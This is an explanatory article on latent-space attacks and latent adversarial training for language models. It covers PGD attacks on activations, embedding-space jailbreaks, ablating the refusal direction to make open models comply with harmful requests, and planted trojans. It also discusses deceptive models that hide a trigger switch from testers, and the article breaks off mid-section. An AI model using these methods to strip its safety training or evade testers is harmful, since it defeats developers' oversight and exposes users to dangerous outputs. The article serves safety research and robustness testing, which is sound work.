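# Latent-space attacks: eliciting model failures that inputs do not trigger, and what compressed representations imply

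## What a latent-space attack is

A latent-space attack makes a neural network fail by changing the numbers it computes internally instead of changing its input. The attacker needs a copy of the network or another way to edit its computation while it runs. Safety researchers use these attacks to look for faults that ordinary testing has missed, but anyone who holds a model's weights can use the same methods to remove its safety training. The main dispute concerns testing, because an internal change may cause bad behaviour that no image or prompt could.

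### Inside the network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes a new vector, or list of numbers, from the one it receives, using weights set in training. The vector at an inner layer, between the input and the output, is called a latent state, or activation. The latent space is the set of all vectors of that length. It includes vectors that the network would never compute from any real input, and much of the argument over latent-space attacks is about those vectors.

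A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding, and ends by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The usual design for language models is the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in terms of a residual stream, a running vector for each token that starts as the token's embedding. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Within a layer, attention moves information from one token's stream to another's, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately.

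The residual stream is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can be tens of thousands wide in large ones. Whatever a layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer removes it. An outsider who adds a vector to the stream therefore changes it the same way a layer does, and later layers receive no separate record of the vector's source.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave. With images, the modification can be too small for a person to notice. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the restrictions on a model's output, such as its refusal to help with harmful requests.

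A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour planted during training that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) planted eight trojans in Meta's language model Llama-2-7B-chat. Each trigger was a keyword from the NATO phonetic alphabet ("alpha", "bravo" and so on), and each response was a nonsense sentence. Twenty-five poisoned training examples were enough to plant each trojan. Since a trigger can be any feature of the input, a tester who does not know the trigger has little information to help find it.

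Unlearning is further training that removes particular knowledge or abilities from a model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to a later Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to remove knowledge of dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and dangerous uses.

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and teaching it to give the right answer anyway. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the mathematical form that later work on latent states also uses. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their network for handwritten digits was still more than 89 percent accurate, and their network for small colour photographs was 46 percent accurate.

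### One objective, two places to intervene

A network can be split at one layer into two parts. The first part, f, turns an input x into a latent state h = f(x), and the second part, g, turns h into an output, so the whole network computes g(f(x)). A loss function L compares the output with the correct answer y and is high when the output is bad.

An input-space attack looks for a small change d to the input:

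maximise L(g(f(x + d)), y) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

A latent-space attack looks for a small change d to the latent state:

maximise L(g(f(x) + d), y) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The norm ‖d‖ measures the size of d, and ε is the largest size the attacker may use. Without that limit, the attacker could replace the input or latent state with an entirely different one.

The latent-space formula applies d directly to the state, after f, so g may receive a vector that f would never produce. In the input-space formula, the change passes through f, so g only receives states that some input produces.

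For text, input attacks and latent-space attacks also differ in practice. Tokens are discrete, and no word lies three tenths of the way from "cat" to "dog", so "x + d" has no meaning for a prompt. Prompt attackers have to swap tokens and test the results. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used method, uses the network's gradients to suggest promising swaps. Latent states are continuous, so "x + d" applies to them directly.

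Training against the attack puts a minimisation around the maximisation. If θ stands for all the network's weights and i runs over the training examples, Casper and colleagues write latent adversarial training (LAT) as:

minimise over θ the sum over i of [ max over dᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + dᵢ), yᵢ) ], subject to ‖dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The trainer alternates between the two problems. It holds the weights fixed while searching for the most damaging dᵢ, then holds that dᵢ fixed while adjusting the weights to bring the loss back down. It then searches again, because the old dᵢ may no longer be the most damaging. Replacing f(xᵢ) + dᵢ with f(xᵢ + dᵢ) in the formula gives ordinary adversarial training. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model that has learned to withstand latent attacks also withstands bad prompts.

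### A toy example

A network with two inputs and two latent numbers is enough to show what is at stake. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = (0.01x₁, x₂²)

and call the two latent numbers h₁ and h₂. Suppose g produces failure A whenever h₁ is above 0.5, and failure B whenever h₂ is below −0.5. Start from the input (0, 0), which gives the latent state (0, 0).

A tester who can edit the latent state finds both failures right away. Raising h₁ by just over 0.5 triggers A, and lowering h₂ by the same amount triggers B, so the two failures are equally close in latent space.

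Only failure A can be triggered by an input. It requires h₁ to be above 0.5, which happens only when x₁ is above 50. A tester who searches only inputs between −10 and 10 never sees h₁ rise above 0.1 and will wrongly conclude that failure A does not exist, even though an input of 51 triggers it. Failure B requires x₂² to be negative, which is impossible for any real number x₂.

The latent state behind failure A is reachable, meaning that some input produces it, while the state behind failure B is unreachable. Unreachable states exist because f is not surjective, which means that some points in its target space correspond to no input. Casper and colleagues note that the maps between layers of real networks are not usually surjective either. They consider this an advantage of the method because it gives a latent attack a chance of covering failures that developers have not found. In the toy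 model, though, the same push that exposes A also produces B, and in a real network there is no two-term formula to show which kind of failure an attack has found.

### Projected gradient descent

Most of the attacks in this literature use one search procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD). For a latent attack it runs as follows.

1. Set d to zero, or to a random vector within the permitted size.
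2. Run the network forward with d added to the latent state, and compute the loss.
3. Run the calculation backward to obtain the gradient, which gives, for each coordinate of d, how fast the loss would change if that coordinate grew slightly.
4. Move d a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
5. If d is now larger than ε, replace it with the nearest vector that is within the limit. This is the projection.
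6. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

Under the L2 norm (ordinary straight-line length), the projection shrinks d to length ε and keeps its direction. Under the L∞ norm (the size of the largest coordinate), it limits each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε. Mądry and colleagues use only the sign of the gradient in step 4, so every coordinate moves by the same amount. A single step of this kind is an older attack, the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent has "descent" in its name because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

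In the toy network, an attacker with ε = 0.6 and a step of 0.25 can trigger failure A by raising h₁. The push on h₁ grows to 0.25, then 0.5, then 0.75, which the projection cuts back to 0.6. This is above 0.5, so the failure appears on the third step. The same procedure on the inputs, with x₁ limited to 10, stops at x₁ = 10, where h₁ is only 0.1. For failure B, the quantity to raise is −h₂. Its gradient in the latent space is the same everywhere, so three steps are again enough. In the input space, the quantity becomes −x₂², whose gradient is zero at x₂ = 0, so a search that starts there never moves. From any other starting point, the search moves back towards zero.

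PGD follows the local slope of the loss, so it can stop at a minor peak and miss higher ones. Mądry and colleagues examined this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The runs ended at many different places, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better, but granted that isolated higher peaks could exist. Their evidence comes from small image classifiers attacked through their inputs. It gives some reason to trust PGD elsewhere, but does not show how well PGD searches the latent space of a large language model.

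Each round requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. Che and colleagues used 600 of each to build a latent-space attack in their experiments. GCG, which searches over prompts, took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes and 10 to 50 backward passes. The texts differed in length, so these counts are only a rough guide to how much compute each attack used.

### The choices that define an attack

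The formula leaves several choices open, and two latent-space attacks can differ so much in these choices that their results are hard to compare.

One choice is the goal. The formula above describes an untargeted attack, in which the attacker pushes the model away from the correct answer y and accepts whatever comes out. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used targeted attacks instead. Their attacker picks a bad output ỹ in advance, for example a helpful reply to a request for dangerous instructions, and looks for the d that makes it likely:

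minimise L(g(f(x) + d), ỹ) over d

An attack can push a model away from a harmless reply and towards a harmful one at the same time. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), the attacker does this by maximising the loss on the harmless reply minus the loss on the harmful one. Targeted attacks can also aim for behaviour that isn't dangerous in the usual sense. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the perturbation pushes a model towards agreeing with undesirable statements from a personality questionnaire.

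An attacker can also choose between computing a fresh d for every input and computing a single universal d that raises the average success over a set of inputs. A universal perturbation is harder to find, but the tester learns more from it. With a fresh d for each multiple-choice question, the search could force the letter of the right answer, and the tester would learn nothing about what the model knows. Che and colleagues made all their attacks universal for this reason. They applied the perturbation to a fixed line of text that came before every biology question.

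The attacker also chooses which layer to perturb and, in a language model, which token positions. Casper and colleagues tried many layers and settled on fairly early ones in transformers (layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier and layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat). Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers at once, each with its own limit, and came to favour four evenly spaced layers. They perturbed only the prompt positions, because the attacker and the trainer used different replies to the same prompt. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) similarly places its four perturbations at roughly 20, 45, 70 and 90 percent of the model's depth.

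The size limit is the least settled choice. A limit on the change to each pixel of an image is easy to interpret because all pixels use the same scale, but neurons can have very different scales. One neuron may vary between 0 and 0.1 over ordinary inputs and its neighbour between 0 and 100. Casper and colleagues therefore tried a normalised distance, which multiplies each neuron's perturbation by that neuron's standard deviation over the current batch of inputs, so that neurons that normally vary more can be changed more. They found no clear difference between its results and those of the plain norm.

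Suppose ordinary inputs to the toy network are spread evenly between −10 and 10. Then h₁ has a standard deviation of about 0.06 and h₂ of about 30. The push of 0.5 that triggers failure A is almost nine standard deviations, while the equally long push that triggers failure B is about a sixtieth of one. Measured in standard deviations, failure B looks far closer than failure A, even though no input can cause it. Normalising the distance corrects for scale but doesn't account for which states are reachable.

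As a second safeguard, Casper and colleagues clipped each neuron's perturbed activation to the range it had taken on the unperturbed batch, to reduce the risk of pushing the model into an irrelevant part of the latent space. In the toy model, h₂ never falls below zero on a batch of inputs between −10 and 10, so clipping rules out failure B, as intended. But h₁ never rises above 0.1 on that batch, so clipping also rules out failure A. The attack could find failure A only if the batch contained an input above 50, and a tester who had such an input would not need the latent attack. Clipping each neuron separately also allows combinations of values that are each normal but never occur together.

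The settings in use vary accordingly:

| Work | What the attacker pushes for | Where | Limit on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues, text generation | Any departure from the desired text | Layer 4 of 32 | Several limits tried, with clipping |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, jailbreak experiments | A chosen harmful reply | Layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, prompt positions only | L2, separate for each layer |
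| Che and colleagues, latent attack | Unlearned biology knowledge | Layer 5, on a fixed line of text | L2, one perturbation for all questions |
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | A harmful reply over a harmless one | Embedding and layers 8, 16 and 24 | L2 below 6.0, 16 PGD steps |
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | A leak of text the model should withhold | Four layers across the depth | L2 of 2.0, 8 PGD steps |

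The limits of 6.0 and 2.0 are not comparable because they apply to different models whose activations have different scales. Casper and colleagues concede that the perturbation size is hard to interpret and that they know no principled way to choose it. A statement that a model "fails under a small latent perturbation" therefore means little unless its author specifies what the perturbation is small relative to.

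### Embedding attacks

An embedding-space attack is a latent-space attack at the earliest possible point. Here f does nothing except look up the vector for each token, and g is the whole of the rest of the model. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, studied this case in models whose weights are public. They left the embeddings of the harmful instruction alone and appended extra vectors to them, which they then adjusted until the model began its answer with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is a guide". Direct changes to the instruction risked overfitting and worse text. The update at each step is the signed one from PGD, with the sign reversed because the attacker wants to lower the loss on a chosen reply:

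new vectors = old vectors − α · sign(gradient of the loss)

where α is the step size. There is no projection step, since they set no limit on size at all. They were interested in the worst the model could do, and an attacker with the weights on their own computer has no reason to stay close to real words. The appended vectors generally match no token in the vocabulary, so nobody could type them as a prompt.

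A latent-space attack can be individual, with new vectors for each instruction, or universal, with the same vectors for all instructions. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) explains that a perturbation computed for one model cannot be moved directly to another, because different models have different embedding spaces.

### Steering vectors and removed directions

Activation steering also edits latent states, but it computes the edit from averages instead of searching for the worst case. The best-known example is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They ran chat models on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, averaged the residual stream over each set, and subtracted one average from the other. They did this at every layer and at each token position between the end of the instruction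 and the start of the reply, then kept the difference vector that worked best on a separate set of prompts.

Adding that vector to the latent state makes a model refuse harmless requests. When they added it in Google's Gemma 7B, the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. In the notation used so far, the edit is

h + αr

where r is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. This is a latent-space perturbation with d = αr. It is universal, because the same vector serves every input, and it needs no PGD.

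Removing a direction is slightly different. The dot product h · r measures how much of the latent state lies along r, and subtracting that amount leaves a state with nothing along r:

h − (h · r)r

The expression (h · r)r is the projection of h on r. In the toy network, let r = (1, 0), which is the h₁ direction. Adding 0.6r to the state (0, 0) gives (0.6, 0) and triggers failure A. Removing r from the state (0.51, 0), which the input 51 produces, gives (0, 0) and prevents the failure. Removal follows the same rule for every input, but the size of the change equals the size of the state's component along r, so it is not limited to a fixed ε.

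Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer and token position in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Models that had refused nearly all harmful requests then complied with many of them. The researchers also showed that editing the weights can give exactly the same outputs as editing the activations. If W is a weight matrix that writes to the residual stream and r is the unit vector along the refusal direction, replacing W with W − rrᵀW stops it from writing along r. The outputs match when this change is made to every such matrix and to the constant terms the layers add. Attacks on latent states are therefore hard to separate from changes to weights, and Che and colleagues call both model tampering attacks.

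The idea that one direction controls one behaviour needs some qualification. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports the same operation on four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Compliance with harmful requests rose in all four, but refusal was harder to separate from the models' general abilities. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes a separate direction for each set of prompts that call for refusal. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that removing a direction may leave the model in a meaningless part of the latent space, because the edit sets a component to zero and zero may not be a normal value for it. In one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, the edit reduced the output to nonsense.

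### Two threat models

A threat model specifies who might cause harm and what they can do. Latent-space attacks are relevant to two threat models, and the same experimental result can be alarming under one and uninformative under the other.

In one case, a real attacker can edit the model. Vassilev and colleagues call this capability model control, in contrast to query access, which only lets a person send inputs and read outputs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has model control, and so does a thief who copies the weights of a closed one. The stakes depend on how capable open-weight models are, and in late 2025 the International AI Safety Report (2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed models. Reachability does not matter to this attacker. Failure B in the toy network is as useful as failure A, because the attacker can set h₂ to −0.51 directly, without needing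 an input that produces that value.

Anyone with full access to a model can also attack it by fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues remark that, with such access, a latent perturbation is just a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, and Che and colleagues could reverse the best unlearning methods with 16 or fewer steps of ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who wants to know whether an open release is safe should run both kinds of attack. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release included neither.

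In the other case, outsiders cannot access the latent states, and a tester edits them. The danger comes from inputs the developer has not thought of, such as a new style of jailbreak, a trojan's trigger or an unusual situation. Casper and colleagues study this case and explicitly exclude attackers with access to the latent space. They perturb latent states as a stand-in for inputs they cannot list. Che and colleagues compare the practice with structural engineering, where a building must withstand loads several times greater than any it is likely to carry. Their reason for testing this way is that a search over prompts can only show that a model is at least as bad as the worst behaviour found so far.

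Failure A is a discovery for the tester and failure B is a false alarm, but they look the same in the latent attack's results and occur at the same distance. Telling them apart takes further evidence, such as an input that produces the failure, or past results in which models that failed under latent attacks also tended to fail when prompted.

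## The case that latent attacks find failures that input search misses

The idea of testing a model by editing its internal states arose because testers can sometimes describe an input that would make a model fail but cannot write it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an extreme example in his essay "Worst-case guarantees" (2019). Suppose a model behaves badly only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. A reader's comment on *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, an essay about models that hide goals of their own, quotes Christiano's conclusion that even an adversary who understood this model perfectly could not find the bad input without factoring the number. If someone factors it years later and the answer circulates, the model will fail in use.

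### Describing a failure without producing it

The example is contrived, but it depends only on the gap between recognising something and producing it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019), a post based on work at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance, extends it to a large family of triggers. The model only has to check whether an input meets a condition, while the tester has to construct one that does. Some conditions are worse for the tester than RSA-2048, because nobody knows whether any input meets them. Another comment on the mesaoptimization essay suggests using a text whose SHA-512 hash, a 512-bit fingerprint, is all zeros. Such a text very probably exists, but no one has proved it.

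Ordinary testing gives limited assurance even against less exotic failures. Hubinger considers a model that has behaved acceptably on n test inputs and will then face m more of exactly the same kind. If the tester starts with no view about the failure rate (a uniform prior), the probability of at least one failure in those m uses is

m / (m + n + 1)

After a million clean tests, the risk of a failure is about 0.1 percent over the next thousand uses and about one half over the next million. The formula also assumes that inputs in use resemble the test inputs. That assumption is false if the model has a trigger like RSA-2048.

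Training a model on the failures that testers find may not remove the ones they miss. According to *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, a model penalized for misbehaving can improve its score either by stopping or by misbehaving only on inputs that the testers do not try.

Christiano's remedy was to relax the adversary's task. Instead of an input, the adversary may supply a description of one, which he called a pseudo-input. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a pseudo-input, and anyone can write it down. Hubinger quotes the two conditions that Christiano placed on any such scheme:

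1. The model can still avoid unacceptable behaviour on every pseudo-input without great difficulty.
2. If the model behaves unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary can easily find one.

"Unacceptable" is much narrower than "wrong" here. Making an honest mistake or doing nothing useful is acceptable, but deceiving the people in charge might not be. *AI alignment 2018 2019 review* justifies this low bar by arguing that robustness to arbitrary mistakes is too much to ask of a machine, since humans don't achieve it either.

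The two conditions are in tension because giving the adversary more freedom makes failures easier to find, but with enough freedom it can make any model fail. Christiano's framework therefore has to exclude descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", which even a safe model would fail on because the failure is part of the description.

Hubinger turned the proposal into a formula. The adversary is an amplified version of the model, in the simplest case a person who can consult the model while answering. This overseer receives the question of which pseudo-input is particularly likely to make the model M recommend something unacceptable, and names a description α. The training penalty is then

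P(α holds in deployment) × P(M behaves unacceptably, given that α holds)

with the overseer estimating both probabilities. The product is the probability that α holds and the model fails on the same input. It therefore never exceeds the model's true probability of failure, and it equals that probability when α covers every failure. If one deployed input in 10,000 contained the factors of RSA-2048 and the model failed on all of them, the penalty for that description would be 0.0001, although nobody had ever produced such an input. The formula also removes the need to ban unfair descriptions. "Inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" has a first factor near zero if the model is safe.

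The second factor is now the difficult one, because the overseer must judge how the model would behave on an input that nobody can run. Hubinger concluded that this judgment depends on transparency, meaning tools for understanding what a model computes, and that the approach has little chance of working without them. One tool on Hubinger's list would show broadly what a model would do in situations like the RSA-2048 case.

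A latent-space attack is an attempt to provide that tool. The tester replaces the description with a vector, adds it to the latent state and runs the rest of the model. But the attack's objective has no counterpart to the first factor. It doesn't measure how likely the altered state is to occur in deployment, or whether it can occur at all, so the size limit ε has to serve as a substitute.

### The Agent and the Surgeon

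*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) moved the attack from descriptions to activations. It proposes training a model, the Agent, against an adversary, the Surgeon. The Agent processes an ordinary input. The Surgeon has access to the Agent's activations and intended output, and looks for a change to the activations that produces a high loss. The trainer then updates the Agent to behave well despite that change. In the RSA-2048 case, some value inside the Agent must record whether the factors have appeared, and the Surgeon can set that value directly without factoring anything.

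Jermyn's main worry was that the Surgeon would win too easily. If the aim is a language model that never writes "kill", the Surgeon can push the final layer towards the tokens that spell the word, which reveals nothing about the Agent. Jermyn would therefore bar the Surgeon from the last few layers, let it alter only about 10 percent of the activations in a layer, and cap the size of each alteration. In a transformer, barring the last few layers achieves less than it appears to, because the residual stream carries earlier changes through to the last layer. The Surgeon could still produce the word by altering an earlier layer, and only the limits on number and size would hinder it.

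The proposal treats these limits as too loose if the Surgeon always wins, no matter how much the Agent trains. Jermyn expected researchers to find workable limits on small models and suggested loosening them as the Agent became more robust.

One reader pointed out that capping the change to each activation could hide the failure the Surgeon should find. Suppose one activation is very large when the factors of RSA-2048 appear and very small otherwise. A Surgeon that can only make small changes cannot flip that activation directly. It would have to adjust the many activations that feed into it, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The reader proposed limiting the total change instead. With 1,000 activations and a cap of 0.1 on each, the changes can add up to 100, but the Surgeon can change the key activation by only 0.1. If the limit were 100 on the sum of the changes (the L1 norm),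 it could change that activation by 100. The L2 norm, which most of the later attacks on language models use, falls in between. Changing all 1,000 activations by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of about 3.2, so an L2 limit of that size would allow a change of 3.2 to the key activation alone.

No choice of norm helps if the model has no switch to find. Jermyn granted that an Agent's computations might be in effect encrypted, so that the Surgeon could not control them. He weakly suspected that early deception would be simple, with one circuit that detects training connected to a switch between good and bad behaviour. The Surgeon would have to find that switch before the model learned to hide it, since Jermyn thought the method could not rescue a model that was already robustly deceptive. A reader objected that the training itself might push the Agent to hide its switch just beyond the Surgeon's reach,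 and Jermyn agreed that it could. The case for latent attacks is therefore stronger for failures that arise by accident, or that someone plants without disguising the circuitry, than for failures that a capable model is trying to conceal.

### The argument from representations

Researchers on image recognition had already trained networks against latent attacks, for a different purpose. They wanted a cheap way to improve resistance to small changes in pixels. Casper and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, combined that technique with the safety researchers' aim and thanked Christiano, Hubinger and Jermyn for their posts. Their argument runs as follows:

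1. The space of possible inputs is too large to search exhaustively, so some failures will escape developers.
2. From layer to layer, a model builds increasingly compressed, abstract and structured representations of the concepts it uses.
3. A small change to those representations can therefore activate the circuitry behind a failure without the input that normally triggers it.

They hypothesize that latent attacks may bring out, with comparatively little effort, failures that input attacks struggle to find. The hypothesis concerns failures that inputs will eventually cause. They explicitly exclude attackers who can edit the model's activations from the threat they consider.

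The first premise is plainly true, since a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token prompts. *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* (Casper, 2024) gives a practical example. Gray Swan AI had released Cygnet, which Casper called state of the art in robustness, and within about a day outsiders had found simple prompts that made it explain how to build Molotov cocktails. The developers' search had missed these prompts. But the outsiders also searched over inputs, so the episode doesn't show whether a better input search would have been enough. Triggers like RSA-2048 and trojans with arbitrary keywords are better examples of failures that input search can hardly find.

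The latent space is also large, so its size alone does not make it easier to search. At every layer of Llama-2-7B, a 20-token prompt is represented by 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 continuous numbers. One reader of Jermyn's proposal doubted that choosing a useful internal change is any easier than finding a bad input. For text, the latent attacker can at least follow gradients directly, but any further advantage has to come from the second premise. If a model represents "this request is harmful" or "the trigger is present" in a simple form, a small change to the activations in the right direction alters how the model interprets a whole class of inputs.

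The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found is good evidence that some behaviours have this form. Refusal is a favourable case for the argument, because developers train it into models deliberately and thousands of ordinary prompts trigger it. A tester could compute the direction from average activations because prompts that trigger refusal and prompts that don't were both available. No one has such examples for an unforeseen failure, so the attack has to find the direction by search.

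The argument depends most on its third premise, that the failure already exists inside the model as working circuitry that the right input would switch on. Casper and colleagues support this by citing studies in which pruning (deleting some of a model's weights) or fine-tuning on a few examples brought back abilities that safety training had appeared to remove. They also cite a comparison of fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around a stable set of capabilities. This evidence makes dormant circuitry plausible, but it comes from changing weights, and there may still be no prompt that activates a circuit restored by pruning.

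An active circuit can also be part of a well-behaved model. One comment on *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* gives the example of a circuit for predicting what a hostile opponent will do. An adversary with access to the internals might connect that circuit to the model's own actions and report a failure. The commenter still thought that a deceptive model would need less alteration than an honest one to turn hostile. If so, the size of the smallest successful attack would help distinguish the two, even when the existence of an attack does not.

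### What passing and failing establish

Casper and colleagues also describe latent attacks as a relaxation of input attacks. In optimisation, a relaxation replaces a hard problem with an easier one that allows every original option and some extra ones. Consider the ball of radius ε around f(x), meaning all latent states within distance ε of it, and suppose that the latent state of another input x′ lies inside. The proof takes two lines:

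Choose d = f(x′) − f(x). Then ‖d‖ ≤ ε and g(f(x) + d) = g(f(x′)).

Therefore the maximum over d of L(g(f(x) + d), y) is at least L(g(f(x′)), y).

The worst loss in the ball is at least as high as the loss on any input whose state falls there. If the worst loss is low, the model is safe on all of those inputs, including ones that no tester has thought of. Input search cannot give this assurance, because it covers only the inputs it tries. A high worst loss tells the tester much less, because the attack has found only a vector d. The proof includes no method for turning d back into a prompt, and it does not establish that a matching prompt exists. When input search finds a failure, the developer has a prompt to examine.

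The bound is about safety only if the loss measures whether a reply is harmful, regardless of the question. A loss that compares the reply with y does not do this, because y is the right answer for x and may be wrong for x′. If x asks for a cake recipe and x′ asks for a bomb recipe, a polite refusal of x′ scores badly because it does not match the cake recipe. A targeted attack comes closer to measuring harm, but it covers only the harmful replies that the tester chose.

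The proof also concerns the true maximum loss, but projected gradient descent returns only the highest loss it found, so a model can pass the test because the search was weak. Clipping the activations, as Casper and colleagues do, removes part of the ball, so the proof no longer covers inputs whose states lie in that part.

Finally, the ball may leave out states that an ordinary input search would reach. In the toy network from the previous section, a ball of radius 0.6 around (0, 0) includes the state of the input (51, 0), which a search between −10 and 10 misses. That search covers the input (0, 1), but this input moves h₂ by 1, so its state falls outside the ball. A latent attack relaxes an input attack only when ε is large enough for the ball to contain every state the input attack could produce, so a tester who relies on one small ball should also test inputs.

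### How large the ball should be

Dangerous prompts may lie far outside any ball that a tester would use. The tester starts from an ordinary request, while a jailbreak may be in another language, in code or in the voice of an invented character, and these differences all change the latent state. A jailbreak of a different length lies outside a ball of any size, because a language model has one vector per token. The latent states of a 12-token request and a 900-token jailbreak have different shapes, so no d added to the first can give the second. The relaxation proof therefore does not apply to prompts of a different length.

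The third premise offers advocates a way round this. The difference between an ordinary state and the state behind a jailbreak can be split into two parts:

f(x′) − f(x) = c + r

Here c is the part that causes the failure, and r is everything else about the prompt, such as its language or subject. If the later layers fail whenever c is present, the attacker can set d = c and ignore r. The attack then finds the failure even though f(x′) is far outside the ball. With the factors of RSA-2048, r would include traces of hundreds of digits, while c might be a single switch. A similar push may work on a request of any length if the switch affects the model in the same way there. This reasoning makes latent attacks much more useful than the proof alone suggests, but it is less certain than the proof because it assumes that the failure depends on a small, separable part of the state. Testers have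 to check that assumption by experiment for each model.

Casper and colleagues know no principled way to choose ε, and Christiano's two conditions show why some models may have no good value. Suppose that flipping a hidden switch takes a push of length 8, while a push of length 5 can directly produce a harmful reply in any model, safe or unsafe. Then ε must be below 5 to give a safe model a fair chance, but at least 8 to find the switch. No value meets both conditions, and a value between 5 and 8 meets neither. Training could change these numbers if it taught the model to withstand direct pushes of length 8, and Jermyn's plan to loosen the Surgeon's limits gradually depends on this.

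### The margin of safety

Advocates reply that a test can be useful even if its conditions never occur. Like Che and colleagues, Casper draws a comparison with construction, noting that engineers often design a building to bear about five times its maximum expected load. They want a margin for errors in their own estimates. Casper recommends testing language models for the same reason, with small perturbations to their activations and brief fine-tuning of their weights.

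Comparing latent attacks to load tests answers the objection that inputs may never produce the attacked state, at least when a model passes. It also changes how to interpret a failure. If a beam breaks at four times the expected load, an engineer concludes that the safety margin is too thin, not that the building will collapse. A developer whose model fails a latent test can likewise conclude that its safety margin is too thin, without claiming that some prompt would trigger the same failure.

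But the engineer can estimate the ordinary load, and the developer cannot. Nobody can say in advance how far a new jailbreak will move a model's latent state, so nobody can say whether a given ε is five times that distance or a fifth of it. The engineer also has a single scale, on which a beam that holds five tonnes will hold one. Distance from one latent state works the same way, since a model with no failures within a distance of 5 has none within a distance of 1. The scale does not extend across prompts, however, because a model could withstand a large change to its latent state on one request and fail after a much smaller change on another.

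Besides using the tests to reduce the number of unforeseen failures, Casper wants to use them to estimate how many remain. This second use needs neither an expected load nor a single scale, and a latent attack does not have to correspond to any particular prompt. It only requires that models that withstand latent and fine-tuning attacks also tend to withstand prompts their developers did not foresee. In the talk, Casper announced a project with Zora Che and others to test that hypothesis by attacking models both with these methods and with prompts, then comparing the results.

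## The case that latent attacks say little about what prompts can do

A company that offers a model only through a chat window needs to know what prompts can make it do. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) argues that a latent attack cannot show this. It proves that activation steering almost always puts a language model into a state that no prompt produces, and it warns against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt could do the same. In the toy network, no input could trigger failure B because h₂ could never be negative. The proof for language models starts with a counting argument.

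### Why prompts reach so few states

With a vocabulary of V tokens and a maximum length of K, there are V + V² + … + Vᴷ possible prompts, an enormous but finite number. Each prompt gives one latent state at its last token, so the reachable last-token states at any layer are finitely many points in a continuous space, and together they have no volume. Similarly, if someone marks a trillion points on a sheet of paper and drops an infinitely fine needle at random, the chance of hitting one exactly is zero.

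If prompts could be any length, there would be infinitely many of them, but they would still be countable, meaning that one could list them as first, second, third and so on. A countable set of points also has zero volume, although its points need not be isolated. For example, the fractions are countable, but there is a fraction between any two numbers.

Let h be the state of the prompt that the attacker steers, and h′ the state of some other prompt. Adding v turns h into h′ only if v = h′ − h. There are only countably many such differences, so a vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of equalling any of them, which is the theorem for random steering vectors.

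Researchers who study which outputs a user can obtain from a model face the same difficulty. *GenCtrl* (2026) and *Controllable AI* (2026) both note that discrete prompts can reach only countably many outputs, so they divide the range of outputs into small cells and determine which cells a user can reach, instead of requiring an exact match.

The steering vectors that people use are not random, however. The refusal direction is a difference between two averages of the model's own states, so it could lead to another prompt's state for a systematic reason. Suppose each average covers only one prompt, p in the first case and q in the second. Then v = f(p) − f(q), and steering q gives

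f(q) + v = f(p)

which is reachable, because p produces it. Mishra and colleagues need to show that such coincidences do not happen with ordinary sets of prompts. They do so by adapting a proof about whether two prompts can ever share a state.

### Different prompts give different states

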